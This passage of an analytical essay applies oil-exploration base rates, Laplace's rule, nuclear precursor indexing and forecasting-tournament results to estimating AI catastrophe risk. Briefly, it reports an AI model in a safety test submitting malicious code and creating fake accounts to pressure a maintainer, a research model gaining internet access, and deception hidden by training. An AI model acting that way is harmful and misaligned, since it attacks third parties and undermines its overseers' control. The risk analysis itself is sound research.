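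Larger errors are easier to find. Forrest's rule implies that a stated 10% chance is really 1%. A company could test that by drilling about 46 wells and rejecting the 10% estimate if it made no more than one discovery. But at $50 million for each dry hole, the test would cost about $2.3 billion, and if Forrest is right, the company would probably find nothing commercial.

Telling a 2% chance of discovery from a 1% chance would take about 1,000 wells, nearly twice the 553 in ExxonMobil's record, all on prospects that almost nobody would choose to drill. If the true chance were 1% and each discovery brought in $400 million, as in the earlier example, those wells would bring in about $4 billion from ten discoveries and lose $49.5 billion on 990 dry holes. Companies could pool their results, but most keep their pre-drilling estimates confidential.

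## What can be looked back on when the event has never happened?

Testing a 1% estimate by drilling would take about a thousand wells, and AI catastrophe has no comparable trials to count. Explorers use the results of past wells both to check old estimates and to make new ones. The calculation for new estimates gives an answer even when the number of past events is zero, but that answer depends heavily on assumptions. For this reason, nuclear regulators also keep records of accidents that nearly happened.

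### Explorers who ignore past wells

Milkov (2017), in *Integrate instead of ignoring*, compared 25 wells that Lundin Petroleum drilled off Norway between 2011 and 2015 with earlier results from the same waters. Lundin's explorers had estimated a chance of success (Pg) well below the historical rate, and had expected discoveries much larger than past ones. Their average Pg was about 26%, while the Norwegian industry's success rate was roughly 40% to 50%, according to slides from a talk by Milkov (2019). He thinks explorers neglect base rates because they don't see how other wells are relevant to their own prospect.

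The Norwegian average includes hundreds of prospects unlike this one, which is a good reason to adjust the base rate but not to start without it. An average Pg of 26% where about 45% of wells succeed implies that the company's prospects are much worse than everyone else's, and few companies would drill 25 wells if they believed that. Estimates can also be too high, and *Base Rate Neglect* (2017) reports that some companies' average estimates are significantly above what the recent success rate would suggest.

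The base rate can change. Norway's success rate was only about 20% fifty years earlier, so an explorer who averaged the whole period would set today's estimates too low. Anyone using a base rate has to decide how far back to count.

### Three successes in four

Peel and Brooks (2016), in *A practical guide to the use of success versus failure statistics*, explain what to do when there are only a few past wells. In their example, a prospect lies beneath a layer of salt and depends on a salt weld, a place where the salt has thinned almost to nothing, to keep petroleum from leaking out. Seismic images of welds are poor, and geologists don't fully understand why some leak. They have only a record of four similar welds, three of which held.

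The obvious estimate is 3/4, or 75%. Peel and Brooks recommend 67%, using the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace published in 1774. After s successes in n trials, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

Laplace assumed that before the first trial, every chance of success from 0% to 100% is equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. Each result makes some of those chances more believable and others less, and the formula gives their average, weighted by how believable each one is. This is the same as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record.

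The correction is large when few wells have been drilled. After one discovery in one well, the estimated chance of success is 67% instead of 100%, while after eight discoveries in 20 wells it is 41% instead of 40%. The correction also helps with the dispute over whether a geological factor can ever be assigned a probability of 100%. If none of ten wells in an area has failed for lack of petroleum supply, the rule gives that factor a probability of 92%, and with 100 such wells it gives 99%.

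A short local record can still mislead, so Peel and Brooks suggest checking it against a global one. If two out of two local traps held, the rule gives a 75% chance that the next one will. If only 20% of similar traps worldwide hold, they would lower that to about 35% to 40%, depending on how far they trusted the local data.

They also set conditions for using past wells at all:

- The old and new prospects should belong to the same play, with no known reason for the new ones to be better or worse.
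- The old wells should have been valid tests, drilled where the petroleum ought to be.
- The earlier drillers should have known about as much as explorers know now.
- Companies should not already have drilled all the best prospects.

The western Atwater fold belt in the Gulf of Mexico does not meet the last of these conditions. Companies drilled ten large structures there and four succeeded, so the rule gives the next one a 42% chance. But the companies had already drilled every obvious structure, and those that remain are deeper or harder to see, so Peel and Brooks expect a lower chance. They are more comfortable using the 40% success rate from Thailand's side of the Gulf of Thailand as a starting point for the neighbouring waters, where a border dispute with Cambodia has kept companies from drilling.

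### Seventy quiet years

Researchers usually date the start of the field of AI to a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. If each year since then is a trial, and a catastrophe is an event in which AI kills at least a million people, the record is zero catastrophes in 70 years. The rule of succession then gives a probability of 1/72, or 1.4%, for the next year. If the analyst instead starts counting in late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, the record is zero in four years and the rule gives 1/6, or 17%.

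Both figures become very large over longer periods. After n years without an event, the chance of at least one in the next m years is m / (n + m + 1). For the 74 years to 2100, that is 51% counting from 1956 and 94% counting from ChatGPT's release. These figures are hard to take seriously, because the only evidence behind them is that no event has happened.

Most of the probability comes from the uniform prior. Laplace's rule gives the event a 50% chance before the first trial, so an analyst using it in 1956 would have put the chance of an AI catastrophe within a year at 50%. Davidson identified this problem in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, which estimates when somebody will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning programs that can do almost any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as a human. Counting from 1956, Laplace's rule gave a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.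 Davidson thought a first-year chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 was more reasonable. Using 1 in 300 lowered the chance of AGI by 2036 to 4%.

We can make the same change for catastrophe. If the chance in the first year is 1 in X, and the prior still counts as one imaginary event, the chance in the next year after n years without a catastrophe is 1 / (X + n). Laplace's rule is the case where X is 2.

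| Assumed chance in the first year | Yearly chance after 70 quiet years | Yearly chance after 4 quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 1.4% | 17% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.59% | 0.96% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.093% | 0.100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0099% | 0.0100% |

The starting date changes the answer by a factor of 12 in the top row but makes almost no difference in the bottom row, because someone who thought a catastrophe that unlikely would have expected 70 quiet years anyway. The historical record therefore barely changes the estimate of anyone who starts with a small probability. In 2022, the superforecasters gave a 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100, which is consistent with a starting estimate of about 1 in 20,000 for 1956, the first year. The 66 quiet years in between would have lowered that yearly chance by only about 0.3%.

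The estimate also depends on the unit of time. Treating the four years since ChatGPT as 48 months raises the chance for the next year from 17% to 20%, although the evidence is the same. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) proposes a correction that avoids this. After n years without an event, the chance of one in the next m years is m / (n + m), whether the analyst counts in years or days. The estimate is still 20% or 1.4% depending on the starting date.

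An analyst could also count something other than years. If ten earlier technologies transformed society and none of them killed a tenth of humanity, the rule gives AI a 1 in 12 chance of doing so over its whole history. Counting the roughly 300,000 years our species has survived gives a chance of extinction from any cause of about 1 in 300,000 a year. Davidson found that counting growth in the number of researchers or in computing power, instead of years, raised the estimate for AGI by a factor of two to four. Sceptics demand a reference class because the estimate depends on choices like these.

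Peel and Brooks's conditions help rule out some of the choices. A well that misses the structure is not a valid test of it, and most of the 70 years of AI are not valid tests either, because a program of the 1970s could not have killed a million people however badly it behaved. Starting from ChatGPT removes those years, but AI has changed so much since 2022 that even the remaining four years are poor matches for the next one. A version of the problem in the Atwater fold belt also applies to AI, because developers tend to release the systems they consider safe and hold back those they don't, so the record may cover mostly the safer systems.

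### What a run of zeros can rule out

Some statisticians would avoid the prior and ask how high the yearly chance could be without making the quiet record surprising. If the chance is p, the probability of n quiet years in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, known as the rule of three. Seventy quiet years give an upper bound of about 4% a year.

This bound is valid but weak. It rules out a yearly chance of 10%, but doesn't help choose between 1% and one in a billion. Four years without the event rule out almost nothing, since even a 50% yearly chance would produce them about 6% of the time. Lowering the bound to the yearly equivalent of the superforecasters' figure would take around 60,000 years without the event, and the risk would have to stay the same throughout.

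For extinction, the evidence may not support even this bound, because nobody would be alive to record the event. Imagine a million planets that all began AI research in 1956. If the yearly chance of extinction is 1%, about 495,000 of them still have inhabitants. If it is 10%, about 630 do. In both cases, historians on every surviving planet find 70 years without an extinction. Some philosophers conclude that survival is no evidence about the risk, as Tegmark and Bostrom argued about the particle collider. Others reply that we should still favour the lower risk, because under the higher one we would almost certainly not be here.

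An AI catastrophe that killed a million people would leave plenty of witnesses, so the fact that none has happened is evidence about the risk, though only about the risk from the systems people have built so far.

### Near misses at nuclear plants

Severe accidents at nuclear plants are also too rare to count, so the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) counts precursors, events in which some of the steps leading to an accident occur. In September 1977, a relief valve at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio opened nine times and then stuck open. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) estimates that this event had about a 1 in 1,000 chance of damaging the fuel in the reactor's core. Eighteen months later, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and part of the core melted.

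The NRC set up its precursor programme that summer. Plants have to report every failure of a safety function, and the NRC screens the reports. Analysts enter the ones that might matter in a computer model of the plant, marking as failed whatever failed in reality. The model then calculates the chance that the remaining safeguards would have failed too. Suppose a storm cuts a plant's outside power. Core damage would also require both backup generators to fail (1 in 1,000) and the staff to fail to restore power in time (1 in 10), so the event has a conditional core damage probability of 1 in 10,000. An event generally counts as a precursor if this probability is at least 1 in a million.

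To turn these into a frequency, the NRC adds up the conditional probabilities for a year and divides by the time that reactors were running. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2018 Annual Report* (2019) defines the index this way:

index = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₖ) / R

Each c is the conditional probability for one precursor, and R is the number of reactor-years, so 100 reactors running for a full year count as 100 reactor-years. In July 2024 a reactor at the South Texas Project lost outside power and shut down automatically, and its emergency generators started. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) gives this event a conditional probability of 4 in a million. About 94 American reactors were operating then, so the event adds about 4 in 100 million to that year's index.

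Precursors can support much finer estimates than a count of accidents. By the rule of three, ten years without core damage at 94 reactors would only show that the risk is below about 1 in 300 per reactor-year. The NRC identified 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, which allows it to estimate risks far below that limit. But two of them account for about 65% of the total estimated risk, so the estimate depends mostly on how accurate the model is for those two.

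The record supplies the number and type of precursors, but the conditional probabilities come from the model, so the result is only as good as that model. *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) reports that the 1990 review found 28 precursors and 53 other potentially significant events that analysts could not assess because it was impractical or they lacked the information. An index that leaves such events out could be too low.

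The early figures may have been too high. The precursors of 1969 to 1979 implied 2.3 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years. At that rate, 100 reactors would have had about ten such cases in the 45 years after Three Mile Island, but American commercial plants had none. The estimate could still have been right for its time, because regulators ordered many changes after the accident, and the estimate for 1980 and 1981 was already 14 times lower. But the NRC acknowledges that its simplified early calculations may have overstated the risk of some events.

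### Which AI incidents are near misses?

Two events in 2026 look like candidates for an AI version of this list. In July, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, an AI model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after a research model gained limited internet access.

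Both events seem to complete part of a path to losing control of an AI system, but nobody can put them into the NRC's formula. The first obstacle is measuring R, the amount of exposure. The British test ran with internet access on and some safeguards off, so an analyst would have to compare it with other tests run that way, not with everyday use of AI. No public body counts such tests across all developers.

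AI incident databases have the same gap. *RiskNet* (2026), a large collection of incidents from news reports, puts about 18% of them under a heading that combines cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. That is a share of the incidents journalists covered, so it can't be turned into a yearly risk. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that such databases can't measure risk without data on how widely people use the systems and what share of incidents get reported. If the number of reports triples while use doubles and the share of incidents reported rises by half, the risk per use hasn't changed.

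*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) suggests that even a lower bound on the number of incidents would help governments assess risks. That is true for common harms such as fraud, but a lower bound can only show that a risk is at least a certain size. People who disagree about catastrophe also need to know how large the risk could be.

Reporting is inconsistent too. American nuclear plants have resident inspectors and face severe penalties for hiding an event, and Sattison describes compliance as virtually absolute. AI doesn't even have an agreed definition of an incident. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) cites work by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which found that rules and databases differ on whether a near miss counts and whether someone must have been harmed. International aviation rules are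 a useful precedent because they require investigations of near misses without blame. European Union financial rules are another because they group incidents that share a root cause. Grouping AI incidents this way would keep 50 reports of one flaw in a widely used model from counting as 50 independent warnings.

Some failures will never reach a database because nobody notices them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* is by a former ExxonMobil reliability engineer who thinks extinction from AI is very likely. The engineer distinguishes evident failures, such as a flat tyre, from hidden ones, such as a flat spare. Training an AI model to pass tests for deception may teach it to deceive more skilfully, which would turn evident failures into hidden ones. Recorded incidents could then fall while the danger grew. Nuclear plants also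 have hidden failures, even with inspectors on site. Of the 90 precursors involving faulty equipment or similar conditions that the NRC found between 2009 and 2018, 23 had existed for at least ten years.

The largest gap is the lack of a model of the steps between an incident and a catastrophe. Nuclear engineers know what has to fail for a power cut to melt a reactor core, and they have tested most of the parts. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how an AI model's attack on a software project could lead to a million deaths. Suppose ten such incidents happen in a year. The yearly risk would be 1 in 100,000 if each had a one in a million chance of ending in catastrophe, but 1% if each had a 1 in 1,000 chance. People who already disagree about AI risk would choose different conditional probabilities, so they would get different results from the index.

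Researchers have started on the simpler parts. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes work by Simon Mylius, who used language models to suggest causes for incidents and arrange those causes in fault trees, which are diagrams of the failures that could combine to produce an event. This could help analysts find recurring causes, but it gives no probability for the steps that haven't happened.

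### Forecasts that people can check now

An AI lookback can score forecasts of events that might come before a catastrophe, though it can't yet score estimates of catastrophe itself. Suppose that in January 2025 a forecaster gave a 60% chance that an AI model would attack a real outside target during a safety test by the end of 2026. She expected developers to give models internet access before learning to contain them. She also gave a 20% chance that such an attack would cause at least $1 million of damage, because she thought nobody would notice it in time.

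The British test settles the first forecast, and it is also relevant to the forecaster's reason, since the model did have internet access. But the institute had deliberately switched off some safeguards, so the event is weaker evidence that developers can't contain their models in normal use. For the second forecast, the institute reported no harm from its test. If no other attack did that much damage, the forecaster should find out why. Someone may have noticed in time, or the attack may have been too clumsy to work.

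Two forecasts are far too few to grade her. A lookback would need many questions on subjects that don't all depend on how fast AI advances.

Forecasters need to record their reasons because a forecast can come true by luck. Milkov's slides quote Albino Quadrelli of the Italian oil company Agip on about 200 successful wells from 2004 to 2006. Quadrelli attributed 74% of the successes to chance, because the predictions made before drilling were wrong or very different from what the wells found. A company that counted only discoveries would have mistaken that luck for the geologists' skill.

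Samis (2019), in *Breathing new life into postmortem analysis*, complains that oil companies far too often fail to investigate a dry hole or blame the wrong condition for it. An AI developer or a forecasting group could apply the dry-hole method to each predicted incident that didn't happen, asking which step stopped it. If a model never attempted the harmful action, that is mildly reassuring. If it tried but lacked the skill, next year's model may succeed at the same attempt. If a safeguard stopped it, the safeguard's record can be measured. The rule of succession would treat all three cases alike, as one more year without a catastrophe.

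## Does accuracy on near-term questions show who is right about catastrophe?

Performance weighting for AI risk gives more weight to people who forecast AI incidents well. This improves estimates of catastrophe only if those people also estimate catastrophe better. The best evidence on whether they do comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Participants answered both questions about human extinction and short-run questions that the institute could score within about three years.

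### Four months of argument

The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to Williams, who wrote up some of the results with the institute. Most superforecasters earn the title by finishing in the top 2% in one year of the intelligence agency tournament that the Good Judgment Project won. The experts worked on AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other threats.

Participants first forecast alone, then joined an online team made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The institute then merged each superforecaster team with an expert team for a second round of debate, and finally everyone submitted individual forecasts again. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) says that participants typically spent dozens of hours on this.

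The institute asked about AI catastrophe, meaning that AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and separately about AI extinction, which included any fall in the population below 5,000. Hadshar, another co-author of the institute's summaries, gives the final medians for 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts:

| By the end of | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, AI experts | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, AI experts |
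|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |

After months of debate, the experts' estimated probability of extinction by 2100 was still eight times the superforecasters', and for 2030 it was 200 times as high. The debate's format may partly explain why the gap remained. Commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one participant doubted that written comments posted at different times could ever change minds on something so complex. Another said they often waited more than a week for a reply and had forgotten the details by then.

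The disagreement was also narrow. Both groups would have given AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 for reducing existential risk. A commenter quoted the study's finding that the participants most and least worried about AI agreed surprisingly closely on 45 shorter-run indicators. If two people make the same short-run forecasts, the results can't show which of them is right about 2100.

### Paying people to predict each other

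The institute could reward accuracy on questions that would resolve by 2030. For later dates it used reciprocal scoring, in which participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted the other participants' forecasts. Those whose predictions came closest to the experts' and superforecasters' answers scored best.

For example, a company could use the method on a prospect that nobody will ever drill. It asks two groups of geologists for the prospect's chance of success and pays each geologist for predicting the other group's median. Geologists who expect the other group to study the evidence carefully should predict the answer the evidence supports, so they have a reason to study it too. But if both groups rely on the same mistaken report about the source rock, they can predict each other accurately and both be wrong. A geologist who spots the mistake will then earn more by predicting the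 other group's wrong answer than by giving the correct one.

In the tournament, superforecasters did better than experts at reciprocal scoring, and in both groups the people with better scores gave lower estimates of extinction. The top fifth of superforecasters gave a median estimate of 0.088% for extinction caused by AI by 2100. The top fifth of AI experts, only five people, gave a median of 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts.

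These scores may mostly measure how close someone was to the majority, in which case they are little evidence for the lower figures. Hadshar notes that superforecasters won by being better at predicting other superforecasters, a small social group whose members often discuss forecasts together. Superforecasters and experts were about equally good at predicting the experts. Karger and colleagues found that people who were very worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was. People often assume that others think as they do, and in a tournament where most estimates were low, that habit helps anyone whose own estimate is low.

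Researchers can also identify good forecasters before their forecasts can be checked. In *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024) found that short tests of reasoning and numeracy predict forecasting accuracy. They measured accuracy on questions about subjects such as economics, politics and popular entertainment, so it is still unclear whether people who do well on the tests would be good at estimating the probability of extinction.

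### The first 38 results

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute published an assessment and summarised it in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened on three AI benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

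| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave the true result two to four times as much probability on all four questions. If the results were independent, multiplying those ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to one result than to four. Counting them as one gives a ratio of about 3 to 1.

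On other questions, the group that expected more progress was less accurate. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The climate experts were presumably different people from the AI experts. But if experts tend to expect fast progress in whatever they study, the AI experts may have done better because progress in AI happened to be fast.

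Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public, but the typical participant was no more accurate than a simple formula that predicted no change. The formula did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly.

The institute then compared each participant's accuracy with their estimates of long-run risks. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. With 169 people, chance alone would rarely produce a correlation above about 0.15, so a strong link would probably have shown up. A weaker one could have been missed, because a score based on 38 questions depends a lot on luck. If only a third of the variation in the scores reflected lasting skill, a true correlation of 0.25 would appear as about 0.14. The questions also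 covered hydrogen and bioweapons as well as AI, so the scores measure general accuracy and are weak evidence of who understands AI.

### How far AI outran the forecasts

The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), focuses on AI. Since June 2025, it has surveyed 339 experts from universities, companies and policy organisations roughly monthly, alongside superforecasters and members of the public (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). In the first three surveys, experts and superforecasters mostly agreed, though superforecasters expected slightly less progress.

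In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared these and other forecasts with events up to October 2026. Todd, who writes about AI and sits on the panel, included his own forecasts and found that he had also underestimated the pace of progress.

| Subject | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems | Median expert: 75% solved by the end of 2030 | 94% solved by September 2026 |
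| AI solving, or helping greatly to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics | Median expert: 60% chance by 2040 | OpenAI published an AI-produced solution to one in September 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

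The Millennium Prize forecast of 60% by 2040 was consistent with an early success. But if the experts had spread that 60% evenly over the 15 years, they would have given each year only a 4% chance. An AI Impacts survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024 was much further off. Its median date for AI solving a problem of that kind was about 2054.

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and the heads of AI companies were only a little too optimistic. Events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario many readers thought extreme when it came out. Forecasts about the wider economy were more accurate. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one.

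Superforecasters have since changed their minds more than experts have. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question about how important AI will be by 2040, on a ten-point scale of technologies. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that superforecasters' average answer rose by 0.39 points and experts' by 0.20. Superforecasters also gave a slightly earlier median date for AGI, 2047 against the experts' 2050. But both groups still underestimated how fast AI would improve in the near term. They expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI model would be able to do software tasks that take a person about three and a half hours, succeeding 80% of the time. Before the survey closed, a model had already reached three hours and six minutes.

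In one early LEAP question, experts predicted what share of panellists would describe AI progress as "rapid" in 2030, and the average answer was 23%. The panel's 2025 report presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the report after readers objected, according to an update in the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate could still have answered 23%, by expecting 23% of panellists to call it rapid. Forecasts made under reciprocal scoring are also predictions of other people's opinions, and they too are easily mistaken for forecasts of events.

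### Scores near zero

Even a perfect record of past forecasts would show little about how well someone estimates probabilities below 1%. According to *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014), the Good Judgment Project told its forecasters that it would grade them by the Brier score. Errors near zero barely change that score.

If the true chance is p and a forecaster states q, the expected Brier score is worse than an exact forecast's by

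(q − p)²

When the true chance is 0.1%, a forecast of 1% is ten times too high but costs only 0.009², or about 0.00008. Under the logarithmic score, the expected cost of an error is

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

| True chance | Forecast | Cost in Brier score | Cost in logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 0.01 | 0.020 |
| 3% | 0.38% | 0.0007 | 0.036 |
| 0.38% | 3% | 0.0007 | 0.019 |
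| 1% | 0.1% | 0.00008 | 0.014 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.00008 | 0.007 |

The Brier score depends on the gap in percentage points, so the expected penalty for saying 60% when the true probability is 50% is over 120 times the penalty for saying 1% when the true probability is 0.1%. Under the logarithmic score, the first penalty is only about three times the second. The logarithmic score also penalizes saying 0.1% when the true probability is 1% more than saying 1% when it is 0.1%, which suits anyone who fears an unexpected disaster more than a false alarm.

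These differences matter when a tournament mixes questions about ordinary and rare events. On the Mathematical Olympiad question, the superforecasters' forecast of 2.3% had a Brier score 0.12 worse than the experts' 8.6%. If the true probability of extinction were 3%, a forecast of 0.38% would worsen the expected Brier score so little that it would take about 170 such questions to equal the gap on the Olympiad question.

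The logarithmic score gives rare events more weight in the total, but it can't make up for missing evidence. If one forecaster says 0.1% and another says 1%, the first scores slightly better each time the event doesn't happen and much worse when it does. One event cancels the first forecaster's gains from about 180 questions where nothing happened under the Brier score, and from about 250 under the logarithmic score. With either score, the institute would need hundreds of questions about rare events that could have happened by now to tell the two forecasters apart, and there are no such questions about extinction.

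The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of 0% if the event happens, so rounding a small probability down to 0 is also dangerous. A commenter on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* noticed that the lowest superforecaster estimate for extinction caused by AI by 2030 appeared as exactly 0, perhaps because of rounding. A tournament that uses this score has to record very small probabilities accurately.

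### Should a poor record on AI progress cost a forecaster weight?

One argument that it does is that the danger depends largely on how capable AI becomes, so a person who misjudges capabilities is starting from the wrong facts. Forecasters' answers support this link between capabilities and danger. In a follow-up survey, the superforecasters put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%, but at 1% if AGI arrived by 2070. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's experts about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives a median probability of 2% by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid.

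A forecaster who expected slow progress and now sees rapid progress should raise their estimate of catastrophe. Suppose, for simplicity, that progress is either slow or rapid, and that an expert accepts the LEAP medians of a 2% chance of catastrophe under slow progress and 10% under rapid progress. If the expert gives rapid progress a 20% chance, their overall estimate is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%. If they give it a 60% chance, their estimate is 6.8%.

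The other view is that predicting what AI can do and predicting what it will do to people are different skills. The same follow-up survey also supports this view. The AI experts who answered it put extinction by 2100 at 2%, or 6% if AGI arrived by 2070. Their estimate was about nine times the superforecasters' without that assumption and still six times with it, so agreeing on when AGI arrives would remove only a small part of the disagreement. Hadshar's summary of the teams' arguments shows that they also disagreed on questions that a mathematics benchmark score can't settle: whether AI could kill millions of people who live in remote places, whether people would hand it control of critical systems, and whether they could defend themselves.

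Trusting near-term records would also mean giving the formula that predicted no change as much weight on extinction as a superforecaster, because it was at least as accurate as the typical participant. But the formula would put the chance of extinction at zero only because extinction hasn't happened yet.

AI forecasters raise the same difficulty. The Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2026 that AI agents had probably matched skilled human forecasters on its benchmark (de Neufville 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). In a summer tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that was not statistically significant (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). If accuracy on such questions were enough to show who is right about catastrophe, anybody could get an authoritative probability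 of extinction by asking a bot. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that researchers still need to learn how this success declines on less traditional questions.

Accuracy probably does decline. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions from four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some of the areas with the greatest consequences.

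People with good records don't agree about AI risk either. A commenter on the institute's announcement named two forecasting groups with especially strong recent results, Samotsvety and Metaculus, and said that both put the risk higher than the average superforecaster did. Hadshar gives Metaculus's estimate of extinction by 2100 as 1.9%, five times the superforecasters' median. The commenter admitted that this was a tiny sample, but an analyst who defers to "the best forecasters" can still change the answer by a factor of five by choosing which ones.

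The second view seems closer to the truth, but it still implies that superforecasters should raise their estimate. Their own answers imply a move from 0.225% towards 1% as an early AGI becomes more likely. The benchmark results alone don't justify replacing their estimate with the experts'. Someone who began by trusting both groups equally would average the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38%, giving a 1.7% probability of extinction by 2100. Weighting the experts 3 to 1 for their better record on AI raises this to 2.3%, and even 65 to 1 raises it only to 3%. So the choice of weights matters less here than it might seem, and neither the superforecasters' update nor the reweighting reaches the 10% or more that some AI researchers give.

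### Results that would settle it

More years without an AI catastrophe won't settle whether the experts or the superforecasters are right. In 2022, the experts' median forecast put the chance of reaching the end of 2030 without one at 99.65%, and the superforecasters' put it at 99.99%. If no catastrophe happens by then, that favours the superforecasters by a ratio of only 1.003 to 1. If none happens by 2050, the ratio is still only about 1.05 to 1.

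The tournament's next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. This question is another test of predicting capabilities, so another win for the experts would not show who is right about catastrophe.

A better test would separately score the same people's forecasts of what AI can do and of the harm it causes. The harm questions might cover losses from AI-run cyberattacks, models that escape their developers' control, and how often safeguards prevent either. If people who predict capabilities well also predict harm well, including when harm won't happen, analysts should give weight to their capability record when estimating the probability of catastrophe. If the two scores are unrelated, analysts should ignore the capability record and weight people by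 their record on harm.

LEAP already has one suitable question. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025. The median expert expects $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. If progress is rapid and losses are only $46 billion, the experts will have overestimated how much damage faster progress does, however well they predicted the progress itself. One such result could be luck, so the test would need questions about dozens of harms with separate causes.

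A useful test would also need questions on which the two sides disagree. LEAP included a question about whether an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. Experts gave it a 62% chance and superforecasters 70%, so we would learn almost nothing about which group to trust if it happened. If worried forecasters instead gave each of 50 independent harms a 30% chance and unworried forecasters gave each 10%, about 15 harms happening would support the worried group, and about five would support the unworried group.

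Someone who expects AI to behave well until it is powerful enough to take over would expect few harms before then, so seeing few harms so far wouldn't count against their view. Forecasters therefore need to say in advance what would change their minds. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to find questions whose answers would do this, and came away with 75. Near-term accuracy can't test the view of a worried forecaster who can't name any result before 2030 that would lower their estimate, or of an unworried one who can't name any that would raise it.

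## Does splitting a catastrophe into steps improve the estimate?

If a forecaster lists the events that would have to come before a catastrophe, other people can check whether those events are happening. Geologists similarly break down a prospect's chance of success (Pg), multiplying the probabilities of factors such as source rock, reservoir and trap. Some AI researchers have copied the arithmetic, giving each step towards a catastrophe a probability and multiplying the probabilities together.

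### Six steps to 5%

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith published the best-known estimate of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He asked how likely it was that by 2070 AI systems would seek power in ways nobody intended and permanently disempower humanity. He split this outcome into steps and estimated the probability of each one, given that the earlier steps had happened.

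| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans and acts strategically, at a reasonable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
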